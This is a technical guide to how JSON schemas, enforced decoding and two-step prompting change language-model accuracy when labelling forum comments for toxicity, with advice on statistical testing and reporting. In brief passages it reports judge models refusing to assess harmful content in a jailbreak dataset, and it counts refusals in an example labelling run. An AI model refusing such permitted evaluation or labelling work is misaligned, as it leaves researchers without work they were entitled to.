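Models usually write less when the prompt asks for a structured format. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the prose ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong least often when the length hardly changed, and more than 40% of them became wrong when the format shortened or lengthened the text the most.

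This is consistent with models leaving out some of their working, but doesn't prove it, since hard questions may cause both erratic lengths and erratic answers. Overall, about 24% of right answers became wrong without the mask and 26% with it. These figures overstate the harm because Lee and colleagues drew one answer per question at temperature 1, so some of these answers would have changed even on a second run in prose.

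The effect also occurs on tasks with no right answer. On 500 writing tasks, asking for LaTeX lowered the quality ratings of five models by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The model that gave the ratings might have been penalizing the markup itself, so the researchers also had the prose rated with the markup removed, and the ratings barely changed.

Most of the accuracy loss remained when the prompt included the schema, two examples, or both.

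### When the mask costs more

Other researchers have measured much larger losses from enforcement. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 short problems each, covering arithmetic, joining letters, tracking objects, true-or-false logic and calendar requests. Ray compared JSON requested in the prompt with an enforced schema whose only field was for the answer.

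Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Without enforcement, nearly all the right arithmetic answers were in outputs that broke the schema, and only 3.3% of outputs were both right and valid. The models had probably written some working around the answer, which the enforced schema did not allow.

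With a strict parser, the change would have made little difference to accuracy: the share of outputs that were both valid and correct went from 12.0% to 11.0%. However, valid outputs with a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total. In a labelling project, cells that would have been empty would have contained wrong labels instead.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, ran the same three-way comparison as Lee and colleagues on competition maths and reached the opposite conclusion. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the schema, and 47.6% when a mask enforced the schema. Across six models, describing the schema lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points.

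Differences in schema probably explain most of the disagreement. Reddy and colleagues' example schema has a single field, "answer". If their maths schema was similar, the models could write out their working in the first two runs but had to answer at once in the third. Lee and colleagues' templates had a field for reasoning, so the mask restricted the models much less.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a schema with only an answer field to reduce accuracy. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) considers formats that permit only a finite list of answers. Under such a format, a model gets a fixed number of steps, however long the input is. That is too few for some problems, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network, unless widely held assumptions about computational complexity are wrong. The model can solve such problems if the format lets it write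 as much reasoning as it needs before the answer.

A JSON object with only a "label" field has no place for the model to write out its reasoning. The theorem that masking can't lower accuracy doesn't rule out a loss here, because it assumes that the reasoning is the same with or without the template.

Another of Ray's results is harder to explain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema with or without enforcement, but the share with the right details was 91.5% without enforcement and 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries produced with enforcement, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. For example, one entry listed a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes long.

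A mask has almost nothing to remove if every answer already fits, so something else probably differed between the two runs. A validator ignores spacing and field order, while an engine may enforce both. The engine could also have mishandled the numerical limit on the meeting's length, the only field that had one. Ray did not test these explanations, so for now the result is a better reason to check an engine than to avoid masks.

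### When the mask helps

Nguyen and colleagues tested their theorem on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They kept the prompt the same with and without enforcement, and separated three kinds of constraint:

- A format constraint requires a JSON object but allows any text as the answer.
- A validity constraint also limits the answer to values that could be right, such as exactly four letters when the task is to join the last letters of four names.
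- A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

The table shows accuracy on the four-letter task. The models reasoned in prose and then gave the answer in JSON.

| Model | No enforcement | Format | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
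| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Enforcing the format alone changed almost nothing for models that already followed it, but the validity constraint helped every model. For example, Llama sometimes listed the right letters in its reasoning and then wrote "H E N E" with spaces, or gave "oya" when the letters were o, y, a and a. The constraint forced an answer of exactly four letters, and with the reasoning still in its context, the model usually wrote the right ones. An enum is also a validity constraint, so this is the part of the study closest to labelling.

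The gains from format constraints were much larger when the models had to put their reasoning inside the JSON object, but most of these gains were in coverage. Gemma scored 0% on school maths without enforcement and 86.7% with both constraints. Only 0.2% of its unenforced outputs counted as readable under the study's strict scoring.

Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. Requiring the output to begin with "Let's think step by step" changed accuracy on school maths by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On competition problems, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3% and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. Such a competition has only 30 problems, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

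Much of the conflict between these studies comes down to two choices, the schema and the scoring:

| Study | Room for reasoning | Right answer in a broken format | Change in accuracy from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | yes | counts as right | −1.6 points on average |
| Nguyen and colleagues, JSON on school maths | yes | counts as wrong | +0.4 to +86.7 |
| Ray, main test | no | counts as right | −8.7 on average |
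| Reddy and colleagues, maths | none in the example schema | counts as right | −9 to −28 |

Strict scoring, which counts invalid outputs as wrong, could turn the loss of accuracy that Lee and colleagues found into a large gain. If right answers were equally common in valid and invalid outputs, strict accuracy would be about 32% without enforcement (0.557 × 57.3%) and about 51% with it (0.922 × 55.7%).

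The two larger studies both attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues also found that most models did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned in prose first, even with the same constraints on the answer. A mask greatly reduces accuracy when the schema leaves no room for reasoning, but otherwise it reduces accuracy only slightly or improves it. Very small models may be an exception, since Ray's evidence on them comes mostly from schemas that leave no such room.

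### Adding a reason field

The easiest remedy is to put a "reason" field before the label, which needs no extra request. In Ray's small test of four models, an enforced schema with only an answer gave 26.8% accuracy, and adding a short rationale raised this to 36.5%.

For larger and newer models, a reason field can be nearly as good as free prose. With the answer constrained in both cases, Qwen3-8B got 90.9% of school maths problems right when it reasoned inside the object and 91.4% when it reasoned before it. On the four-letter task, it scored slightly higher inside the object, at 79.6% against 76.4%. Smaller and older models lost more accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B got 63.4% of the maths problems right when it reasoned inside the object and 75.8% when it reasoned before it. Llama 3 8B got only 2% of the four-letter answers right when reasoning in JSON, compared with 71% in prose.

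The reasoning field can also fail without a visible error, because a model may fill it with a summary instead of its working. Qwen3.5-4B wrote about 164 tokens per maths problem in JSON and 281 when it reasoned in prose first. For the forum comments, a short reason such as "Sarcastic praise" is probably enough, but if the codebook has three rules to apply in turn, the field's description should ask for each result.

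A model with a thinking mode can reason before it starts writing the JSON object. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, turning on thinking raised the open models' accuracy on structured answers by 9.2 points on average, and nearly closed the gap with prose answers on the reasoning tasks. The prompt still asked for a format, but in most models' thinking, less than 3% of the sentences mentioned it.

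Accuracy improved on average, but not reliably. It rose significantly in 43 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. Thinking did not help on the writing tasks. It can also add hundreds of tokens per item, which is a lot for a one-word label.

### Labelling in two steps

Two-step labelling keeps the format out of the first prompt altogether. For the comment about the map, the first request contains the definition of "toxic", the comment, and an instruction to explain the judgement and end with a verdict. The model might answer:

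> "Well done, genius" sounds like praise, but the next sentence mocks the user for needing three tries to read a map. That insults the user's competence, so it fits the definition. The two could be friends who joke like this, but on balance, the comment is toxic.

The second request contains this answer, without the comment, and an enforced schema. It produces the row for the dataset:

```json
{
  "verdict": "On balance, the comment is toxic.",
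  "label": "toxic"
}
```

In Lee and colleagues' tests, answering in two steps raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over asking for the format directly. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in only 2. The two-step method is therefore safer than thinking, though its average gain is smaller. On the writing tasks, it recovered part of the lost quality.

Lee and colleagues estimate that the second request roughly doubles token use. A researcher can avoid most of this increase by having the first answer end with a line such as "Verdict: toxic". A program accepts the label if it exactly matches a permitted one, and sends only the remaining answers to the second model.

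The conversion step can change the label. If the first answer ended with "I lean towards calling it mildly toxic", one converter might output "toxic" and another "unclear". A converter might also mistake "could be friends who joke like this" for the conclusion. These differences affect borderline comments most, so they can shift the share of "unclear" labels even if overall accuracy hardly changes.

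A converter that is given the original question can answer it again instead of only converting the first answer. In Lee and colleagues' design, the second request included the task as well as the first answer, and Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points higher on the science questions than it had in prose. Copying answers couldn't raise the score unless the program that scored the prose had missed some of them. The second call may therefore have answered some of the questions itself, which is why the converter in the example above is not given the comment.

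Conversion errors can easily cancel out the benefit. Suppose the first answers are right for 88% of the comments, compared with 86% for a single JSON request. If the conversion turns 3% of the right answers into wrong labels, the two-step method's accuracy falls to about 85% (0.88 × 0.97), unless the conversion also corrects a similar number of wrong answers. Comparing a hundred or so first answers with their converted labels is enough to reveal an error rate of this size.

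### Reasoning and label in one request

A researcher who controls the decoder can get both parts in one request by switching the mask off for the reasoning and on for the label. Banerjee and colleagues built a method called CRANE on their theory. The model writes freely until it produces an opening delimiter such as "<<", and the decoder then enforces the grammar until the closing delimiter. Banerjee and colleagues report gains of up to 10 points over both ordinary and fully constrained decoding on symbolic maths and logic problems.

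The method depends on the model writing the delimiter, and on it doing so at the right time. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, a paper that came out before their theorem, use the token with which the model would normally end its answer. When the model is about to stop, the decoder discards that token and starts the enforced object instead. For the comment about the map, the output would be the same prose as above, followed by:

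```json
{"label": "toxic"}
```

The choice of trigger can greatly affect accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also tried using an opening curly bracket as an additional trigger for the enforced part. Models sometimes write one in the middle of a calculation, and the decoder then cut off their reasoning and forced an answer. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school maths fell from 93.4% to 61.9%, but the extra trigger did almost no harm on classification tasks.

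With the end-of-answer trigger, every output in the parsing tests was readable, and the object usually added only about 5 to 20 tokens. On symbolic maths, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59%, compared with 33% for CRANE. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers took CRANE's scores from the earlier paper but graded their own formulas by hand after finding errors in the dataset's solutions. They also accepted some variants as equivalent, such as different ways of rounding.

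The model can still make mistakes when it converts its own reasoning to JSON. In one case the prose ended with "$52,500" but the object contained "52", probably because the mask blocked the comma. In another, the model concluded that the answer was 0 and then entered 30. A program can search the saved prose for verdicts that contradict the label.

Researchers who use a commercial service usually can't turn on a mask partway through an answer. They can approximate this by asking for prose followed by a JSON object and extracting the object with a parser, but the model can then output a label outside the enum. Using a thinking mode with structured output is often simpler.

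### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues propose a form of two-step answering in which the second step is given both the original prompt and the first answer, which they call a draft. The model writes the draft without restrictions. The same model or a smaller one then writes the final object while the decoder enforces the schema.

The proposed explanation for the benefit is that a draft leaves the mask with less probability to remove. Without a draft, a model that would naturally begin with "The answer is" gives an opening bracket very little probability, so the mask has to remove most of what the model would otherwise write. Once the answer is in the context, the model gives more probability to the right value and to the brackets and field names that the schema requires.

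Average accuracy across six models and four maths and logic datasets rose from 32.9% with enforcement alone to 43.5% with a draft. On school maths, a 1-billion-parameter model improved from 15.2% to 39.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter model from 86.4% to 95.2%. Much of this gain may come simply from letting the models reason, because the main comparison does not include a schema with a reason field, which would have been a fairer baseline.

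Splitting the work between two models can save money. A 7-billion-parameter model that wrote drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the JSON objects scored about 91% together on school maths, more than the 14-billion-parameter model with format enforcement alone.

A researcher can also spend more by generating several drafts. Taking a majority vote over 13 drafts raised average accuracy on school maths from 78% to 83%, with little further gain after about seven. Another rule keeps the draft whose final object needed the least masking. With *Z* for the share of probability on allowed tokens at each of the *T* steps of that object, the score is

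$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log Z(s_i)$$

and the highest score wins. This rule favours drafts that are easy to put into the schema. A draft that plainly says "not toxic" would beat a careful one that hesitates, even if the careful one is right, so voting seems the better choice for labels.

The second step receives the comment again, so its final label can differ from the draft's verdict. Reddy and colleagues count these disagreements only when they affect correctness. Counting all of them is useful in a labelling project, because the comments where they occur tend to need a human reader.

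### How far this applies to labelling

Almost all of these results come from maths, science questions and puzzles, where a missing step usually means a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues chose tasks that need a lot of reasoning and expect smaller effects on simpler ones. None of the experiments used a codebook whose gold labels depend on human judgement, such as one for toxicity.

The closest thing to a labelling test is a small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which four models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt asked for exactly one of these two words, without JSON or reasoning. Restricting the output to these words did not change accuracy for three models and raised it from 94.6% to 94.8% for the fourth. The models evidently followed the instruction already, so the restriction could hardly raise or lower accuracy.

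In a third version of the experiment, the prompt still named "Positive" and "Negative", but the decoder allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Some of the substitutes may have been ambiguous. Even so, the labels in the enum should match those in the prompt word for word. Renaming "not toxic" to "acceptable" in the schema but not in the prompt could reduce accuracy more than the choice between JSON and prose is likely to.

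In the earlier paper, Nguyen and colleagues also reran Tam and colleagues' four classification tasks with two older models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its first two columns of results are Tam and colleagues' own figures. The paper calls the JSON figures "constrained", but they match the results for JSON that was only requested in the prompt.

| Task | Model | JSON requested | Prose, then extraction by a second model | Free reasoning, then enforced answer |
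|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial topics | Llama 3 8B | 57.7 | 60.3 | 64.5 |
| Financial topics | Gemma 2 9B | 70.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Plausible sports sentences | Llama 3 8B | 73.4 | 69.5 | 77.4 |
| Plausible sports sentences | Gemma 2 9B | 72.7 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| Type of stereotype | Llama 3 8B | 39.5 | 65.3 | 74.0 |
| Type of stereotype | Gemma 2 9B | 65.6 | 69.8 | 74.5 |
| Diagnosis | Llama 3 8B | 23.4 | 12.0 | 30.6 |
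| Diagnosis | Gemma 2 9B | 53.0 | 22.9 | 50.1 |

Most of the large advantage that JSON seemed to have over prose in the 2024 experiments on choosing among 49 diseases came from bad extraction. On the same diagnosis task, Gemma has since scored 22.9% when a second model extracted its diagnosis from prose, and 50.1% when it reasoned freely and then gave an enforced answer itself. In the logs, the second model added phrases such as "the final answer that matches the given list" before a correct diagnosis, which made it harder to match with the list. An enforced enum in the second step would have prevented this.

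Free reasoning followed by an enforced answer scored best or close to best in every row, so it is a reasonable choice for someone running a small open model, though the size of the benefit is less certain. On the stereotype task, Llama scored more than 30 points higher with this method than with requested JSON, but no higher than the 74.6% it scored with JSON mode. For Gemma on financial topics, all three methods scored within 0.2 points of each other.

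For a label that takes one judgement, there is little evidence that a second request or a draft is worth adding, particularly with a recent closed model. An enforced schema with a short reason before the label is a sensible starting point. The case for two steps is stronger if the codebook has rules that build on one another, or if the model is small and keeps giving three-word summaries as its reasons.

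## Testing a template before a labelling run

Published experiments don't reliably predict how a template will affect accuracy on a new task. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on maths, science and logic problems when they asked for JSON. In *Capacity, Not Format*, the same model was 36.2 percentage points less accurate on hard maths problems when answering in JSON than when it reasoned freely, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.6 points. The two studies used different prompts and templates. A researcher labelling ten thousand forum comments has to test JSON on a few hundred of them to find out how it affects the labels.

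### Setting up the comparison

The researcher draws a random sample of comments and has people label them without seeing any model output. The model then labels the same comments in the three ways that Lee and colleagues compared: prose, JSON requested only in the prompt, and JSON with the schema enforced. In this test, each prose answer ends with a line such as "Verdict: toxic".

Everything except the template stays the same, including the category definitions, examples, model version, temperature and token limit. A general model name such as "latest" is risky, because the provider may change the model behind it between two runs. The researcher should also decide before the test how the parser works and how to count comments without a label. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep improving the parser for whichever format is doing badly.

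A pilot with about 30 other comments is enough to write the parser, provided they are as unpleasant as the real data. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges of other models' output. They first checked the format on 15 entries chosen to contain nothing offensive, and 30 models passed. Problems appeared on the full datasets. With the longest prompt, models of up to 32 billion parameters often formatted only 74% to 85% of their answers correctly on a set of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). Some models refused to judge harmful content, and several answered "somewhat_similar" though the only options were "similar" and "not_similar".

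### Counting the disagreements

Suppose the researcher compares the free-form run with the JSON run on a gold sample of 500 comments. Comments without a permitted label count as wrong.

| | JSON right | JSON wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form right | 400 | 35 | 435 |
| Free-form wrong | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

The free-form prompt is right on 87% of the comments and the JSON prompt on 84%. McNemar's test, which Yuan and colleagues used to compare formats, uses only the 55 comments that exactly one prompt got right. If the prompts are equally accurate, each of these comments is like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 55 tosses split at least as unevenly as 35 to 20:

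$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{55}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{55} \approx 0.058$$

Equally accurate prompts would therefore produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that JSON lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that JSON is harmless, because the data are compatible with a loss of between almost nothing and about 6 points.

A test that treated 87% and 84% as results from separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.18. It would overestimate the uncertainty, because both prompts were tested on the same easy and hard comments. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that ignoring this pairing can make the margin of error 2.2 times too large in typical comparisons of two versions of a model.

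McNemar's test has several versions. The exact version, whose formula is given above, gives a p-value of 0.058 here. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of a split of exactly 35 to 20 and gives 0.044, and the approximate version found in many textbooks gives 0.043. These values are nearly the same evidence, but they fall on both sides of the usual 5% threshold. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no real difference. At the 5% level, the exact test raised a false alarm only about 2% of the time on average, so it is stricter than it needs to be and misses real differences. The mid-p test's false alarm rate never went above 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, and *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, also notes that researchers often prefer it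 for small and moderate samples. The choice of version has to come before the results, since anyone who tries all three can pick the answer they like.

A few disagreements can be enough evidence that two methods differ if nearly all of them favour the same method. In a 20-item example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method is right on eight items that the other gets wrong, and the reverse happens once. The exact p-value is 0.039.

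*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a comparison of free-text and multiple-choice answers on 60 patient descriptions. Free text raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model by 16.7 percentage points and lowered that of a 12-billion-parameter one by 10 points (p = 0.031 for both). If the researchers used the exact test, the smaller model must have gained 14 correct answers and lost 4, while the larger one lost 6 and gained none. The opposite results are another reason to repeat the test when changing models, even within one family.

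### How many comments would settle it

The sample size needed depends on the true gap between the prompts, δ, and on the share of comments for which exactly one prompt is right, *d*. In the example, these are 0.03 and 0.11. Rearranging a formula from Kübler and colleagues for a two-sided test at the 5% level gives the number of comments needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap:

$$N \approx \frac{d\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{0.11 \times 2.8^2}{0.03^2} \approx 960$$

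A 90% chance of detecting the gap requires about 1,280 comments. With 500, the chance is a little over half, so the inconclusive result is unsurprising. Detecting a gap of one point would take about 8,600 comments at the same rate of disagreement. Few projects can collect that many gold labels, so a test can rule out a large loss but rarely a small one.

The researcher can save most of the work by running both prompts on 1,280 comments and having people label only those on which the two runs differ. Kübler and colleagues show that removing the items on which both runs are right or both are wrong does not weaken the test. In this example, people would label about 140 comments, or slightly more if both runs are sometimes wrong in different ways. The labellers should not know which prompt produced which label. This method shows which prompt is more accurate, but the researcher still needs a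 random gold sample to measure how accurate it is.

Researchers who try ten versions of a template and keep the best one should test it again on new comments. Even if all ten are equally good, one will score highest by chance.

### The same accuracy with different errors

A small difference in accuracy can hide a large change in the labels. Suppose that 100 of the 500 comments are toxic, that neither prompt produced any "unclear" labels, and that the errors were these:

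| | Free-form | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments missed | 30 | 65 |
| Harmless comments labelled toxic | 35 | 15 |
| Total errors | 65 | 80 |
| Comments labelled toxic | 105 | 50 |

As before, accuracy is 87% for the free-form prompt and 84% for the JSON prompt. But the free-form prompt labels 21% of comments toxic, close to the true 20%, while the JSON prompt labels 10% toxic. The prompts disagree on 55 comments, all of which only the free-form prompt labelled toxic. The free-form prompt was right on 35 of these and the JSON prompt on the other 20.

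McNemar's test can also compare the labels themselves, regardless of whether they are correct. The split is then 55 to 0, which is practically impossible by chance. The template clearly changes the labels, although its effect on accuracy is uncertain. This check needs no gold labels, so the researcher can run it on several thousand comments.

*BenSyc* (Noshin, Dip and colleagues, 2026), a Reddit study, contains an equally extreme contrast, though between models rather than templates. The models judged whether 1,078 replies to posts in Bengali and English were sycophantic (sided with the poster). Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 2 9B were both right about 56% of the time. Their published precision and recall imply that Gemma 4 missed about 450 sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged about 20, while Gemma 2 missed about 90 and wrongly flagged about 380. Gemma 4 would therefore put the share of sycophantic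 replies at 14% and Gemma 2 at 80%, compared with 54% in the gold labels.

Breaking down errors by gold category also shows where the format matters. In the study of patients, much of the smaller Gemma model's gain from free text came from one urgency category, where its accuracy rose from 10% to 80%. A change like that usually suggests that the model interprets the category's definition differently in the two formats, so rewriting the definition may help more than changing the format.

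F1 scores can hide the same problem. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on 1,000 pairs of program functions, each pair containing a function with a security flaw and the same function after programmers had fixed it. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, at 0.672, but a program that labelled every function vulnerable would have an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2 labelled both functions vulnerable in 82% of the pairs and got both right in only 11%. If a template raises F1 on the forum comments, it is therefore worth checking whether the model has become better at recognising toxic comments or just uses the label more often.

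The 45 comments that both prompts got wrong are also worth rechecking, because their gold labels may be wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used an automated checker with web search on 998 questions for which most models disagreed with the official answer. The checker found that the official answer was wrong for 23.8% of them.

### Running the same prompt twice

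Some of the 55 disagreements would probably have occurred even if the prompt had not changed, because a model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero. Kübler and colleagues explain that computers round the numbers inside a model, and that the rounding errors depend on the order in which the numbers are added. This order can vary with the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is processing. The resulting small differences can change which token the model chooses.

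Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 models five times on the same items at temperature zero. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every combination of model and prompt. At 95.5% agreement, about 22 of 500 labels would differ between two runs of the same prompt.

The researcher should therefore run each prompt at least twice and compare how many labels change between runs of the same prompt with how many change between prompts. If repeating the free-form prompt changes 50 labels, the 55 disagreements with JSON are little evidence of a template effect. If repeating it changes only five, most of the 55 disagreements come from the template. Random changes tend to go both ways, so 55 changes from "toxic" to "not toxic" and none in reverse would be hard to explain as noise.

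Random changes rarely create a false difference in accuracy, but they can hide a real one by adding disagreements in both directions. Taking the majority label from several runs reduces this problem, but it only makes sense if the researcher can also label the full dataset several times. Otherwise, the test measures a better procedure than the one that will produce the labels.

### Reading the verdict

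The program that extracts the labels can change the result as much as the template does. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured this by prompting each model to begin with "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable", then extracting verdicts from the same outputs in two ways. A simple parser read the verdict line, and three other language models read the whole answer and reported its conclusion.

For most of the 68 models, the method made almost no difference. The median change in the share of pairs judged correctly was 0.1 percentage points. For individual models, however, it ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, for several reasons:

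- Ministral 3 8B often put its verdict in bold. The parser did not expect the asterisks and missed 14.1% of the verdicts. Allowing for them raised the model's score from 8.3% to 11.4%.
- One of the judges, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes read "not vulnerable" as vulnerable, which lowered GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 6.4%.
- A modified version of gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" on the first line almost every time, but its explanations often came to the opposite conclusion. Its score was 0.6% with the parser and 16% to 18% with the judges.

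Judges can also return a verdict for an output that contains none. Grok 4.3, acting as a judge, labelled all 86 empty outputs it received "not vulnerable". The judges had to return true or false in a JSON field, with no option for a missing verdict.

Berriche and colleagues found much larger effects when they examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. Primus-Merged, a small security model, scored 0.3% on one benchmark when its whole output had to match the answer, and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. On another benchmark, the official program reported 100% accuracy for Gemma 4 because it counted only the two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were right. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gave 0.2%. These are the worst cases. Among the eight models affected by the choice of extraction rule, the median difference was 1.3 points, which is still almost half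 of the 3-point gap in the example.

Some settings stop the model from giving an answer. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because the scoring program found a few correct letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. In another benchmark, Gemma 4 copied a placeholder from the answer format. A JSON template with `"label": "your label here"` carries the same risk. Reading 20 raw outputs from each run would reveal these problems.

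For JSON, the parser also has to allow for text around the object. When Biskupski and Kleber asked for JSON in the prompt, models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the object somewhere in their output, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. A strict parser would have made JSON look like a bad format for most of these models, so the researchers searched the output for the object. They later relaxed the parser further because Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets and they did not want to exclude such a strong model so early. They apparently did not apply the new parser to the seven models that had already failed. In a comparison of templates, any change to the parser should apply to all the runs.

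The safest approach is to use a simple parser for every run, extract labels from a sample of the same outputs with a second method, and check the differences by hand. If the two methods' results differ more often for prose than for JSON, part of the template's apparent effect comes from the extraction.

### What to report

Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in the documentation of each of the eight benchmarks, and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from that alone. One benchmark's paper described random sampling, but the published program always picked the most probable token. For Primus-Merged, this difference changed whether the answer was right on 274 of 500 questions.

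A report on a labelling run should give the following details:

- the full prompt, with the category definitions and any examples
- the schema, with the fields in the order in which the model wrote them
- the enforcement method (prompt only, JSON mode or constrained decoding) and the name and version of the engine or service
- the exact model version, the dates of the run, the temperature, the token limit and any reasoning setting
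- coverage, for the whole dataset and for each gold category in the test sample
- the number of failures of each kind, such as refusals, truncated answers, broken JSON and labels outside the list, counted after removing code fences so that they do not hide other faults
- the number of retries, what the retry message told the model, and how many labels came from a retry or a repair
- the treatment of unlabelled items, and accuracy both with and without them
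- the results of the comparison with free-form answers, including the number of disagreements in each direction

For the forum comments, part of such a report might read:

> The model gave a permitted label to 9,940 of 10,000 comments (99.4%). Of the other 60, it refused 31, and 17 answers reached the token limit. The remaining 12 still had a label outside the list after two retries. We labelled all 60 by hand, and 38 were toxic.

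Models that fail completely belong in the report too. Noshin and colleagues logged every parsing failure, but left some models out of the main results because too few of their outputs were valid or their behaviour was unstable. Another researcher choosing a model for the same task would want to know those models' coverage.

The researcher should also keep the raw output of every request, including failed attempts, and publish it where privacy and copyright allow. The researcher can then try a different parser, or a different rule for missing labels, in minutes and without new model calls. Because the model's answers stay the same, the researcher can also measure the exact effect of that one change. Running the model again would mix the effect of a new parser with random variation, and the provider may have withdrawn the model after a year or two.
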